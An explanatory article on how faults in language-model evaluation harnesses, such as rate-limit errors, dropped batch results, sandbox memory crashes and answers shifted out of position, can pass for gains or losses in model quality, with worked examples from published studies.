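# How faults in batch evaluation pipelines pass for changes in model quality: lost items, unreadable answers and repair by regular expression

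## How a batch evaluation turns replies into a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, each with a reference answer or a test that decides whether a reply is correct. A program called a harness scores a model by sending it every item, storing the replies, extracting an answer from each one, checking that answer against the reference answer or test, and averaging the results. A run is one pass of one model over all the items under fixed settings. The score depends on the harness as well as the model, so it can fall when the harness loses or misreads replies, even if the model is as capable as before.

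In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For one test, they took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises that runs each submitted program against its own tests. They asked the models for "the code only", submitted every reply unedited, and counted it as "directly executable" if the site accepted it. The share of GPT-4's replies that were directly executable fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

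The main cause was that the June version put three backticks before and after its programs. Chat windows use these Markdown marks to display code in a box, but Python cannot run a file that contains them. Chen and colleagues later removed everything that was not code and scored the programs again.

| Version | Reply as it came | Non-code text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
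| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The June version of GPT-4 scored 5 out of 50 before the clean-up and 35 after it. The clean-up turned a drop of 42 percentage points into a gain of 18. That gain is nine problems, too few to show with much confidence that the June version was the better programmer, but the results are no longer evidence that it was worse.

Chen and colleagues stood by their finding. The prompt asked for code only, and the March version of GPT-4 complied but the June version did not, which they call "still a problematic change in behavior". The change would have been a problem for anyone whose software passed GPT-4's replies straight to a Python interpreter.

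Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, criticised the first version of the paper for lacking the second column of figures. They distinguish capability, which is what a model can do, from behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. On their account, a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap, developers do it regularly, and it can bring out a capability or suppress it, so we should expect behaviour to drift between versions while capability stays much the same. They also complained that the paper did not evaluate whether the code was correct. That is a little unfair, since LeetCode accepts only programs that pass its tests. The measure did include correctness, but combined it with formatting in one number.

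Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability. The harness should have removed the backticks if the test was meant to measure programming ability, but not if it was meant to measure how well the model follows instructions.

### One item, step by step

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, is a simple example. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, describes how different harnesses handle it.

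The harness first puts the question and its four options into a prompt template. A widely used template from OpenAI includes an instruction to end with a line that reads "Answer:" and a letter. Another, from the non-profit EleutherAI, ends with an invitation to think step by step. Epoch AI tried several prompts and several temperatures (the setting that controls randomness) on one open model, gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about the same spread as between repeated runs of a single set-up, so the wording made little apparent difference for this recent reasoning model.

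The harness then sends the prompt over the network to a provider, the company that hosts the model, and usually has many requests in progress at once. "Batch" can also refer to prompt batching, which puts several items into one prompt and asks for all the answers in one reply, or to a provider batch job, a file of separate requests that the provider processes later, usually at a discount. In all three cases, the systems around the model can fail. The provider may reject a request because too many came at once, or the connection may drop. These failures are called infrastructure errors. When the item is a task for an agent, a model that issues commands and acts on the results, they also include crashes of the sandbox, the isolated container in which the commands run.

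Even when a reply comes back, it may be empty or incomplete. Epoch AI found that some providers cut replies off before they reached the length limit it had requested.

The extractor then searches the reply for the final answer. For multiple choice, it is typically a regular expression (regex), a text pattern that might, for instance, match a capital letter from A to D after "Answer:". If the reply ends "so the correct option is C", that pattern matches nothing. This is a parse failure, meaning that a reply arrived, and may well be right, but the extractor could not get an answer from it. The harness may attempt a repair, which is any further step to recover an answer after the first extraction fails, such as trying a looser pattern or asking a second model.

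A grader decides whether the extracted answer is correct. For GPQA-Diamond, it only has to compare two letters. Mathematics needs more care because the same quantity can be written in several ways. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, a comparison of three successive OpenAI models, Xu and Wu (2026) look first for an exact match and then for a match after symbolic simplification. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a test suite. Some benchmarks of factual questions use a second language model for both extraction and grading, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of that model can change the score considerably.

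Finally, the harness divides the number of correct answers by the number of items. With 198 items, each is worth about half a point, so ten correct but unreadable replies can lower a model's score by about five points. The denominator rule determines which items count in the total, and therefore whether an unreadable reply counts as wrong or is left out. Coverage is the share of items that received a usable verdict. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, infrastructure problems limited it to 477 of them, a coverage of 95.4%.

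### The pipeline as a formula

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write this chain as a set of nested functions:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here m is the model and S is its score. The formula reads from the inside out:

- D is the dataset, the items and their reference answers. Example of a fault: the reference answer to an item is wrong.
- P is the prompt specification, which covers the instructions, any worked examples and the chat format. Example: the template contains a placeholder for the answer, and the model copies the placeholder.
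- I is inference, the generation of the reply, with its length limit, its provider and its stop sequences (strings at which generation halts). Example: the stop sequence is a line break, and the model produces one before it reaches its answer.
- E is extraction and scoring. Example: the prompt asks for the answer on the last line, but the extractor takes the last match anywhere in the reply.
- A is aggregation, the step from item results to a benchmark score. Example: the harness averages one percentage taken over all items with another taken over readable replies only.

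Berriche and colleagues used the formula to audit eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. They ran 10 models: two proprietary models, four general models with downloadable weights and four specialised in security. For each benchmark they compared the documented procedure with the released code and, where they could, changed one setting at a time to measure how far the score moved. They found 15 recurring failure modes, meaning features of the procedure that can change a score without any change in capability. Every benchmark had at least two. They chose cybersecurity partly because its structured answers make faults easy to detect. They expect the mechanical faults may turn up in other fields but did not test this, so the frequencies they found may not hold beyond these eight benchmarks.

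Because the functions are nested, each works only on the output of the one inside it. If a reply ended before giving its answer letter, no extractor can recover the letter. The work needed to correct a fault also depends on where it occurs. A new extractor, grader or denominator rule can be applied to the stored replies, which is called re-scoring. A new prompt or length limit requires re-generation, which means asking the model again and getting new replies. Chen and colleagues re-scored the same replies after removing the backticks, so the two columns of their results are easy to compare.

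The same model can give different replies to the same prompt, so I is not a fixed function, although the notation makes it look like one. S therefore varies from run to run even when nothing is broken. For this reason, Xu and Wu ran each of their 900 items 50 times on each model.

### Why a fault can look like a change in the model

A fault that affects every model equally does limited harm to comparisons, since all the scores move together. A fault that affects models unequally changes the gaps between their scores. Suppose a model would answer a share *a* of the items correctly, a fault destroys a share *f* of its replies whether they are right or wrong, and the harness counts lost replies as wrong. The model's score is *a*(1 − *f*). The scores of two equally able models with loss rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ will differ by *a*(*f*₂ − *f*₁), and a reader who sees only the scores will mistake this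 for a difference in ability.

In real evaluations, loss rates differ enough between models for this to matter. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a study of systems that choose between several models, reports parse failure rates of 12.4% for a small model and 5.4% for a larger one on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. It attributes most of these failures to replies that hit the length limit. If both models would otherwise have scored 80%, those rates alone would put their scores 5.6 points apart. The true effect is probably smaller, because hard questions tend to draw long replies, so many of the lost answers would have been wrong anyway.

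Reply length also varies between versions of one model family, and newer versions are not consistently longer or shorter. Xu and Wu sent identical requests to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the average reply shrank from 7,653 tokens (word fragments) with GPT-5.4 to 3,705 with GPT-5.5. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, replies grew by almost half on IFBench, a test of instruction following, but shrank by a quarter on a test of graduate-level knowledge. Xu and Wu set no length limit. A harness with a limit of 10,000 tokens would have cut off more of GPT-5.4's mathematics replies than of GPT-5.5's, and would have made the newer model's gain look larger than the real 7.3 points.

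Xu and Wu's IFBench results closely resemble the backticks case of 2023. The benchmark's official checker gives a strict score and a loose score, which applies the same checks after removing some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Out of 15,000 replies per model, format failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while plainly wrong replies went from 4,528 to 4,534, so formatting accounts for almost all of the decline. Penalising format failures is legitimate on a test of instruction following, and Xu and Wu treat the strict score as primary. But none of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks is meant to measure format compliance, and on those the same formatting habit would have falsely appeared as a loss of knowledge.

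A model's speed and newness can also affect its score. In Epoch AI's tests, a few replies hit the ten-minute time limit, which a slow model or a slow server will reach more often. Epoch AI also found that providers served GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators want results for new models as early as possible, when the software that serves them has the most bugs. A new model can therefore appear weaker on release than it will a few weeks later, even if its weights have not changed.

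A fault that affects only one model is easy to mistake for a problem with the model itself. In the cybersecurity audit, each of the three failure modes at the inference stage affected only one of the 10 models.

A fault can also make the newer version look better. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 inside an agent built with LangChain, a software framework, on questions that require several Wikipedia look-ups. Exact matches rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In the example they print, the March version found the right answer but did not put it in the format LangChain expected, so LangChain returned a parsing error. They do not say how much of the 36.6-point rise this explains, so it would be rash to credit the June version with all of it.

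The same confusion arises outside benchmarks. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about worse replies to three changes that affected its coding tool and two related products. The changes did not affect the interface developers use to reach the model directly.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs, because formatting errors and misread instructions may not show up in overall scores. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

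### Errors in the benchmark itself

Berriche and colleagues count wrong reference answers among their 15 failure modes because the dataset is a stage in their formula. Unlike a fault in the machinery, a wrong reference answer is part of the published dataset and is the same for every model. It recurs in every run, even when the harness works correctly, until someone corrects the data. It can still distort a comparison between models, because a model that gives the true answer loses the point and one that repeats the benchmark's mistake gains it.

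Such errors are also hard to find. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most of their models disagreed with the reference answer, and had an automated checker with web search examine 998 of them. It confirmed 238 errors in the benchmarks, while 653 of the flags were false alarms.

A benchmark can mislead even when every reference answer is right. The most widely quoted result in the first version of the GPT-4 study was that accuracy on 500 questions asking whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered that a number was prime, while the June version almost always answered that it was not. In most cases, neither version tested for divisors. The harness had read the replies correctly and the answer key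 contained no mistakes, so re-scoring could not have exposed the problem, and different questions were needed. A later version of the paper includes composite numbers.

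## Failed requests and crashed sandboxes in parallel runs

A reasoning model can spend a minute or more on a hard question, so sending 2,000 items one at a time could take more than a day. Harnesses therefore run many worker processes at once, each of which takes an item from the queue, sends the request, waits for the reply and stores it before taking the next. With enough workers, the harness sends more requests than the provider will accept.

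### From a rejected request to a wrong answer

Providers limit how many requests a customer may send in a given period and return an HTTP 429 error instead of a reply when a request exceeds the limit. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the worker waits briefly before retrying and waits longer after each further rejection. Jitter, a small random addition to each wait, keeps the workers from all retrying at the same moment. The procedure in *How to handle rate limits*, a programming guide from OpenAI, stops at a maximum number of retries. If the last one fails, the data are missing, although the guide lists recovery "without crashes or missing data" among the benefits of backoff.

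At that point the client library raises an exception. The harness catches it and carries on, so that a failure on item 1,640 does not end a run of 2,000 items. What the harness stores for the failed item depends on a line or two of code that the evaluator may never have read.

When a request fails or a sandbox crashes, the harness may store an empty string. The extractor finds no answer there, and the item is counted as a parse failure or a wrong answer. Unless the harness also stored the error, the item looks the same as one where the model gave an empty reply. The harness may instead fill in a default value, such as option A or zero, which will sometimes be right by chance. Some harnesses write no row at all, so the item is missing from the results file. If the harness then divides by the number of rows, the item is missing from the denominator too.

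When Epoch AI compared providers on GPQA-Diamond, it retried each item up to three times and deliberately scored any that still failed as incorrect. Several providers returned rate-limit errors, especially for GLM-4.6 when accessed through the routing service OpenRouter, and these errors lowered their scores substantially. Counting errors as wrong answers is reasonable for testing providers, but when Epoch AI publishes scores for models, it clears all the errors first, "except in pathological cases".

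### A limit of 20 requests a minute

Suppose a provider accepts 20 requests a minute and resets its counter at the start of each minute. The harness has eight workers and each reply takes ten seconds, so without the limit the workers would send 48 requests a minute. After a rejection, a worker retries up to five times, waiting one, two, four, eight and then sixteen seconds, for a total of 31 seconds.

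| Time | Event | Accepted so far this minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | All eight workers send an item | 8 |
| 10 s | All eight send a second item | 16 |
| 20 s | All eight send a third; the provider accepts four and rejects four | 20 |
| 30 s | The four workers that got replies send another item; the provider rejects all four | 20 |
| 51 s | The items first rejected at 20 s fail their fifth retry, and the harness drops them | 20 |
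| 60 s | The counter resets | 0 |
| 61 s | The items first rejected at 30 s get through on their fifth retry | 4 |

The same happens in each later minute, with 20 replies and four lost items, so the harness loses one item in six. A model that would have answered 80% of the questions correctly scores 67% if the lost items count as wrong.

One more retry, 32 seconds later, would have saved every item, because the attempts would then span 63 seconds and always cross a reset. Using three workers instead of eight would also have saved every item, since three send only 18 requests a minute. Neither change would slow the run much, because the provider limits replies to 20 a minute.

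Real limits can be stricter. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, rejected requests count towards the per-minute limit, so constant retrying can prolong the problem. OpenAI may also enforce a limit over shorter periods, so that 60 requests a minute becomes one a second. Enforced that way, a limit of 20 a minute would become one every three seconds, and eight workers starting together would exceed it immediately. The official client libraries also retry automatically. If a library makes three attempts per call and the harness makes six calls for an item, that item can generate 18 requests.

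The number of lost items can depend on the model being tested. OpenAI limits tokens as well as requests, and setting the output limit higher than necessary can contribute to token-rate errors. An evaluator who gives a verbose reasoning model more room to finish may therefore see more rejected requests for that model than for a terse one. Rate limits also differ between models, and some model families share one. OpenAI's *Error codes* notes that the limits apply to a whole organisation, so a colleague's job uses up the same allowance and can make a harness lose items with settings that worked the day before.

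OpenAI returns a 429 error when requests come too fast, but also when an organisation runs out of prepaid credit or reaches its spending limit. Waiting a few seconds does not help in the last two cases, and every request fails from then on. A harness that works through the items in order therefore loses the end of the benchmark, including whole subjects if the items are sorted by subject.

### Losses in provider batch jobs

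Evaluators can avoid most rate-limit problems by using a provider's batch jobs, which cost half as much as ordinary requests at the three largest American developers. But batch jobs can lose items in other ways, and the details differ between OpenAI's *Batch API*, Anthropic's *Batch processing* and Google's *Batch API*.

| Provider | Where failed requests appear | What happens at the deadline | How long results stay available |
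|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In a separate error file | After 24 hours, unfinished requests go to the error file | 30 days by default |
| Anthropic | Among the other results, marked "errored", "canceled" or "expired" | After 24 hours, requests that have not reached the model expire | 29 days |
| Google | Among the other results, as a status object in place of a reply | After 48 hours, the whole job expires and leaves no results | 6 weeks |

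OpenAI's output file contains only successful requests, so a program that reads no other file will miss the failures. If 40 of 2,000 requests expire, the file has 1,960 lines. Morph, another provider, does write model errors to its output file, but it leaves the error field empty, so only the status code on that line shows that the request failed. A harness that relied on the error field would treat the error message as the model's reply.

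Results may also come back in a different order from the requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users to match replies to requests by an identifier that the user attaches to each one. Matching by line number is risky even when the order is right, because one missing line shifts every line after it. Suppose a model would answer 80% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 items correctly, but request 50 fails. The first 49 items are still matched to the right replies. Each of the next 148 is matched to the reply for the item after it, which with four options will be correct about a quarter of the time. The score therefore falls to about 38%.

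A successful result from Anthropic's API may still be incomplete. If a request uses server-side tools such as web search, the reply can include a marker showing that the model paused before finishing its turn. The harness has to send the paused reply back so that the model can continue, or it will score an unfinished answer.

Replies can also be lost after they arrive. A simple harness keeps its results in memory and writes them to a file at the end, so a crash at item 1,900 loses all 1,900 results. Saving in blocks is safer but can leave gaps. If each worker saves after every 100 items while a shared counter tracks the run's progress, a harness that resumes from the counter after a crash will skip whatever the workers had finished but not yet saved, which is up to 99 items per worker. It is better to append each result to the file as it arrives, with the item's identifier, and to compare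 those identifiers with the full list on restart. A provider batch job survives a crash on the evaluator's side, because the replies stay on the provider's servers until they expire.

### An error message scored as an answer

A retry can help with a rate limit or a server fault, but an invalid request will fail every time. SecEval, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, allows a model five tokens for its answer, enough for a few letters. The auditors ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which requires an output limit of at least 16 tokens, so Azure rejected all 2,189 requests with status code 400, the code for an invalid request.

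The harness stored each error message as the model's reply. The extractor then searched the messages for the letters A to D and occasionally found one that matched the answer key. GPT-5.4 answered no questions but was credited with about seven, a score of 0.3%. When Berriche and colleagues raised the token limit to 16, the model scored 81.4%.

A score of 0.3% is suspicious because picking one letter at random would earn about 14% on SecEval, which has 1,262 questions with one correct option and 927 with several. A partial failure would be much harder to notice. If Azure had rejected a tenth of the requests, the score would have been about 73%, which is believable for a somewhat weaker model. Counting empty replies would not have exposed the fault, because the error messages were not empty.

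Anthropic advises trying a single request of each kind before submitting a batch job. One test request to Azure would have revealed the problem.

### Failed calls logged as decisions

In a simulation, a failed call can become an action. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) put language models in charge of a supply chain made up of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. A separate agent runs each company, and in each of 12 periods it decides how much to order from the next company up the chain or, for the supplier, how much to produce. The main economic measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. A high ratio means that small changes in demand have grown into large swings in orders. Each model played six games, using three sets of customer demand fixed by random seeds, each with and without a fire at the supplier's plant,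 for a total of 288 decisions per model.

In the first round, Amar ran three small models in parallel and allowed up to five retries per call. GLM 5.3 Flash had no failed calls. GPT-6 Luna had eight, because the account was limited to 20 requests a minute. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 22, because its replies hit a 4,000-token limit. The program recorded each failed call as the company ordering nothing and breaking a rule.

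Both entries distorted the results. A false zero among ordinary orders raises their variance, which raises the bullwhip ratio. It is also hard to spot, because DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions even in the second round, when few calls failed.

Failed calls also distorted the count of rule violations. GLM broke the rules seven times, mostly by ordering more than it could pay for, and DeepSeek and Luna each did so once in the second round. The first round's log, however, recorded at least 22 violations for DeepSeek and at least eight for Luna, all from failed calls. GLM would have seemed the most compliant of the three, although it had the most real violations.

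For the second round, Amar made the program respect the 20-a-minute limit, lengthened the waits between retries, ran fewer calls in parallel and raised the length limit to 12,000 tokens. Luna had no more rate-limit failures, and its only remaining failure was a malformed reply. DeepSeek still failed seven times, each time because it used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and wrote no answer. The program now records failed calls separately from violations. Amar recommends that every evaluation with several agents distinguish "the agent decided X from the agent never decided".

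The second round also led to a correction of an earlier draft, in which Amar had blamed failed calls for Luna's first-round results. Luna's three games with the fire had no failed calls in either round, yet their results differed greatly between rounds with the same seeds. In one game the supplier's bullwhip ratio rose from 8.0 to 134.2, and in another the factory's rose from 6.9 to 113.4. Amar's explanation is that a supply chain magnifies small differences in early decisions, so the ordinary randomness of a model's replies can produce a calm game or a chaotic one.

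| Luna's factory, mean bullwhip ratio | Without fire | With fire |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 63.6 | 59.5 |
| Second round | 17.1 | 99.4 |

The fire seemed to make almost no difference to Luna's factory in the first round, but to multiply the ratio by about six in the second. Some first-round games without the fire included failed calls, which may have contributed to this difference but cannot account for the change in the right-hand column.

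An evaluator who finds a fault can be too quick to blame it for every odd number in the run. Amar's eight failed calls were a real fault, but it took a clean rerun to show that they explained less than they seemed to. A few conclusions held in both rounds. For instance, DeepSeek amplified demand more than a textbook ordering policy did at every stage of the chain. Amar now publishes a table of each model's failures next to the results and keeps superseded runs instead of overwriting them.

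### When a crash costs a success

With agent tasks, the harness has to keep a sandbox running as well as a connection to the model. In Terminal-Bench, agents solve tasks by typing commands into a terminal, and each task comes with recommended amounts of processing power and memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

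The discrepancy came from how Anthropic enforced the memory limits. Container software takes two memory settings, the amount it guarantees and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike could kill a container that would otherwise have finished. The service behind the official leaderboard tolerates short spikes.

Anthropic then tested six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It reports error rates for three of the settings.

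| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Most of the fall in errors, 3.7 points, came between 1x and 3x, where the score barely moved. Above 3x, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every crash avoided there had become a success, more than half of that rise would need another explanation. Someone who saw only the first and last rows would miss this and conclude that nearly every crash had prevented a success, since errors fell by 5.3 points overall and the score rose by 6.

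Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading for a correct solution when it ran out of memory and lost its container. Above 3x, the extra resources let the agent try things that a smaller sandbox rules out, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. Additional memory therefore makes the benchmark more reliable up to about 3x and makes the tasks easier beyond that.

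The p-value alone is weak evidence that the crashes were harmless, because Anthropic reports a spread of just under 2 points across the moderate settings, about what we would see if half of the avoided crashes had turned into successes. Its observations of what the agents were doing when they crashed are more persuasive. Either way, an evaluator cannot correct a score by adding the crash rate to it. The formula *a*(1 − *f*) in the previous section assumes that a fault is equally likely to destroy right and wrong answers, but running out of memory seems to happen more often to agents that are already going wrong.

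Sandbox crashes also affect some models more than others. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The choice of memory limit therefore favours one approach over the other. Anthropic found that the limits affected several of its own models in the same direction, though by different amounts, but it did not test other companies' models rigorously.

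The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software repair tasks need less memory. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with 10 attempts at each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. It advises evaluators to set the guaranteed memory and the kill limit separately, and to choose them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It suggests scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match their settings.

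Other crashes are unrelated to how the agent approaches a task. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 by Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. Z.ai installed a system package that the agent crashed without, and on one task it capped the number of visible processor cores so that parallel builds no longer ran out of memory. It reported that its environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A missing package can stop an agent that was about to succeed as easily as one that was failing, so these crashes probably prevent more successes than the ones Anthropic studied.

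A broken environment can also raise a score. On one task, a faulty build left the grader without the reference it needed, so the grader passed solutions it should have rejected. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired the build, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

### How many Terminal-Bench trials fail

To study why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues kept only the trials that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. They discarded the roughly 27% of trials that ended in a sandbox crash, a failure of the program running the trial, an interruption at the provider, an authentication error or a timeout during set-up.

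This 27% is far more than Anthropic's 5.8%, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic ran its own models on its own cluster and counted mainly container errors. Buchanan and colleagues used models from several companies through several providers, and their filter removed every kind of infrastructure failure. They do not break the 27% down by model or task, so readers cannot tell whether the remaining trials are a fair sample.

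In trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, timeouts counted as the agent's own result, although a timeout also depends on a limit that the evaluator chose. More than half of the failed trials ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, two of the programs that connect a model to the terminal. A timeout does not always mean failure, because the grader still checks whatever the agent has left in the sandbox. Of the timed-out trials that it graded, 11.8% passed. A harness that marked every timeout as wrong without checking would record those passes as failures.

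Time limits can also make a difference in speed look like a difference in ability. With the default limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher when it ran in OpenAI's Codex program than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard agent program. Most of Codex's apparent advantage was speed. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank from 30 points to 5 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

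Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they expected agents to need, then chose settings generous enough not to affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The maintainers report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, though they give no figures. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model and replies that exceed the output limit.

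Some models still run out of time, including Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes hit the eight-hour limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens over its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers treat any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, so evaluators must rerun the trials. If only the grader changes, they just have to regrade the old trials.

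## Skipped and shifted answers when one prompt holds many items

An evaluator who keeps hitting a rate limit can send fewer requests by using prompt batching, which puts several items in each prompt under one copy of the instructions. Cheng, Kasai and Yu introduced the technique in *Batch Prompting* (2023) and warned that performance can suffer on complex tasks and with long inputs.

Researchers put many items in one prompt mainly to save money. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a researcher who wants to classify 100,000 texts on four variables. This takes 400,000 calls with one text and one variable per prompt, but only 4,000 with 25 texts and all four variables per prompt. Token costs fall by over 80% because the instructions are sent far less often. Batching also saves time. In *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with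 Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, Qu, Madden and Li (2026) found that every call has a fixed delay of up to about 1.7 seconds. Putting 100 short texts in one prompt cut the total time by a factor of up to 14.

In a provider batch job, the model receives one item at a time, and the provider's software keeps each reply with its identifier. Prompt batching puts many items in one prompt, so the model itself has to match each answer to its item. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tried both methods. In provider batch jobs of 7,605 requests each, every reply from gpt-5.5 was usable, and after retries, so were all but one from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Prompt batching was much less reliable on some tasks.

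### Faults in a list of answers

The model may skip an item, answer one twice, merge two similar items into one answer, or add an answer for an item that does not exist. The list of answers may stop early, for instance at the length limit. The model may also give a label that is not allowed, such as "mostly positive" when the choices are positive, negative and neutral.

Models skip questions often enough that developers write prompts to prevent it. *UNICBench* (2026), a counting benchmark, sends all the questions about a document together, tells the model "do NOT skip any" and states exactly how many answers it must give. Such instructions do not always work. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave reasoning models several problems per prompt and told them to answer one by one. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 often concentrated on the first question,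 and omitted questions were one of the two main causes of its errors.

The answer format can also make omissions more likely. *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2024) had seven models classify batches of texts, either by giving each text a label or by listing the numbers of the texts that belonged under each label. Accuracy was 12 percentage points lower on average when the models made lists. In a list, a model could put the same text under two labels or leave it out, which is harder to do when every text has its own line.

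Some harnesses record a skipped item as a judgement by the model. In *Likert or Not* (2025), models ranked documents by relevance and sometimes failed to return all the document identifiers. If retries did not help, the program gave each missing document the lowest rank and a relevance score of zero, as if the model had judged it irrelevant.

### How one skipped item shifts the rest

Suppose a prompt holds 50 items in random order, from four equally common classes. The model answers 90% of items correctly but skips item 11, so it returns 49 answers. If the harness matches answers to items by position, items 11 to 49 each get the next item's answer and item 50 gets none, as happens when a provider's results file is missing a line. About a quarter of the shifted answers are still correct by chance.

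| Items | Expected correct, matched by position | Expected correct, matched by identifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 × 0.90 = 9.00 | 10 × 0.90 = 9.00 |
| 11 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 |
| 12–49 | 38 × 0.25 = 9.50 | 38 × 0.90 = 34.20 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 × 0.90 = 0.90 |
| Total | 18.75 of 50, or 37.5% | 44.10 of 50, or 88.2% |

A model that skips an item loses credit only for that item if the pipeline matches answers by identifier. Matching by position can lower its score by more than half, depending on where the skip happens. A skip at item 1 would leave a score of 24.5%, while a skip at item 50 would leave 88.2%. The average over all 50 positions is about 56%.

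Over a whole run, the damage can look like an ordinary drop in score. If four of 40 prompts each contain one skip at a random place, the score for the 2,000 items falls from 90% to about 86.6%, even though only four answers are missing. With identifiers, the score would be 89.8%.

Counting the answers would catch each of these skips, but not every shift. Suppose the model skips item 11 and later answers item 40 twice. It returns the requested 50 answers, but items 11 to 39 are each matched with the answer to the next item, and the expected score for that prompt is 52.3%.

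### How often batching fails

Pipal and colleagues tested eight models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation, which trained assistants had already labelled. The models classified the tweets on four variables, with 2 to 6 possible labels each, in batches of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000. For six of the eight models, accuracy at 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 points of accuracy at one tweet per prompt. Qu and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy at up to 100 texts per prompt on simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

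The prompts in the tweet study asked only for a list of labels in the order of the tweets. The replies didn't show which label belonged to which tweet, so skipping one tweet would have shifted all the later labels. Since even occasional shifts would have lowered the scores by several points, the stable scores suggest that shifts were rare for most of the models in batches of up to 100 tweets.

With batches of 250 tweets or more, two small OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points and produced many parse failures. Misplaced labels may have contributed, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish them from worse judgement. The results for the largest batches are also uncertain. Pipal and colleagues ran each condition once, and one variable had labels for only 783 tweets, so at a batch size of 1,000 all of them fit in a single call.

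Hilbig ran five open-weight models on 34 political-science tasks of 293 to 500 items each, with ten items per prompt. He measured performance mainly by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Compared with one item per prompt, each model's average F1 changed by between −0.025 and +0.010, counting unusable output as failure. But Gemma 4 26B gave unusable output for 72% of the items in one task, which required seven yes-or-no labels for each Mexican freedom-of-information request. In a separate trial on ten tasks, gpt-5.5 gave unusable output for 68% of the items in one task, a set of news stories about American protests. With one item per prompt, only 95 of 147,825 outputs across all nine models in the main benchmark were unusable.

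The averages barely moved because each failure affected one task among 34. Even the best model scored only 0.502 on the freedom-of-information task with one item per prompt, so a fall to zero there would have lowered Gemma's average by no more than 0.015. Of the 170 combinations of open-weight model and task, only seven had failure rates of 5% or more, and six of those involved Qwen3 30B-A3B.

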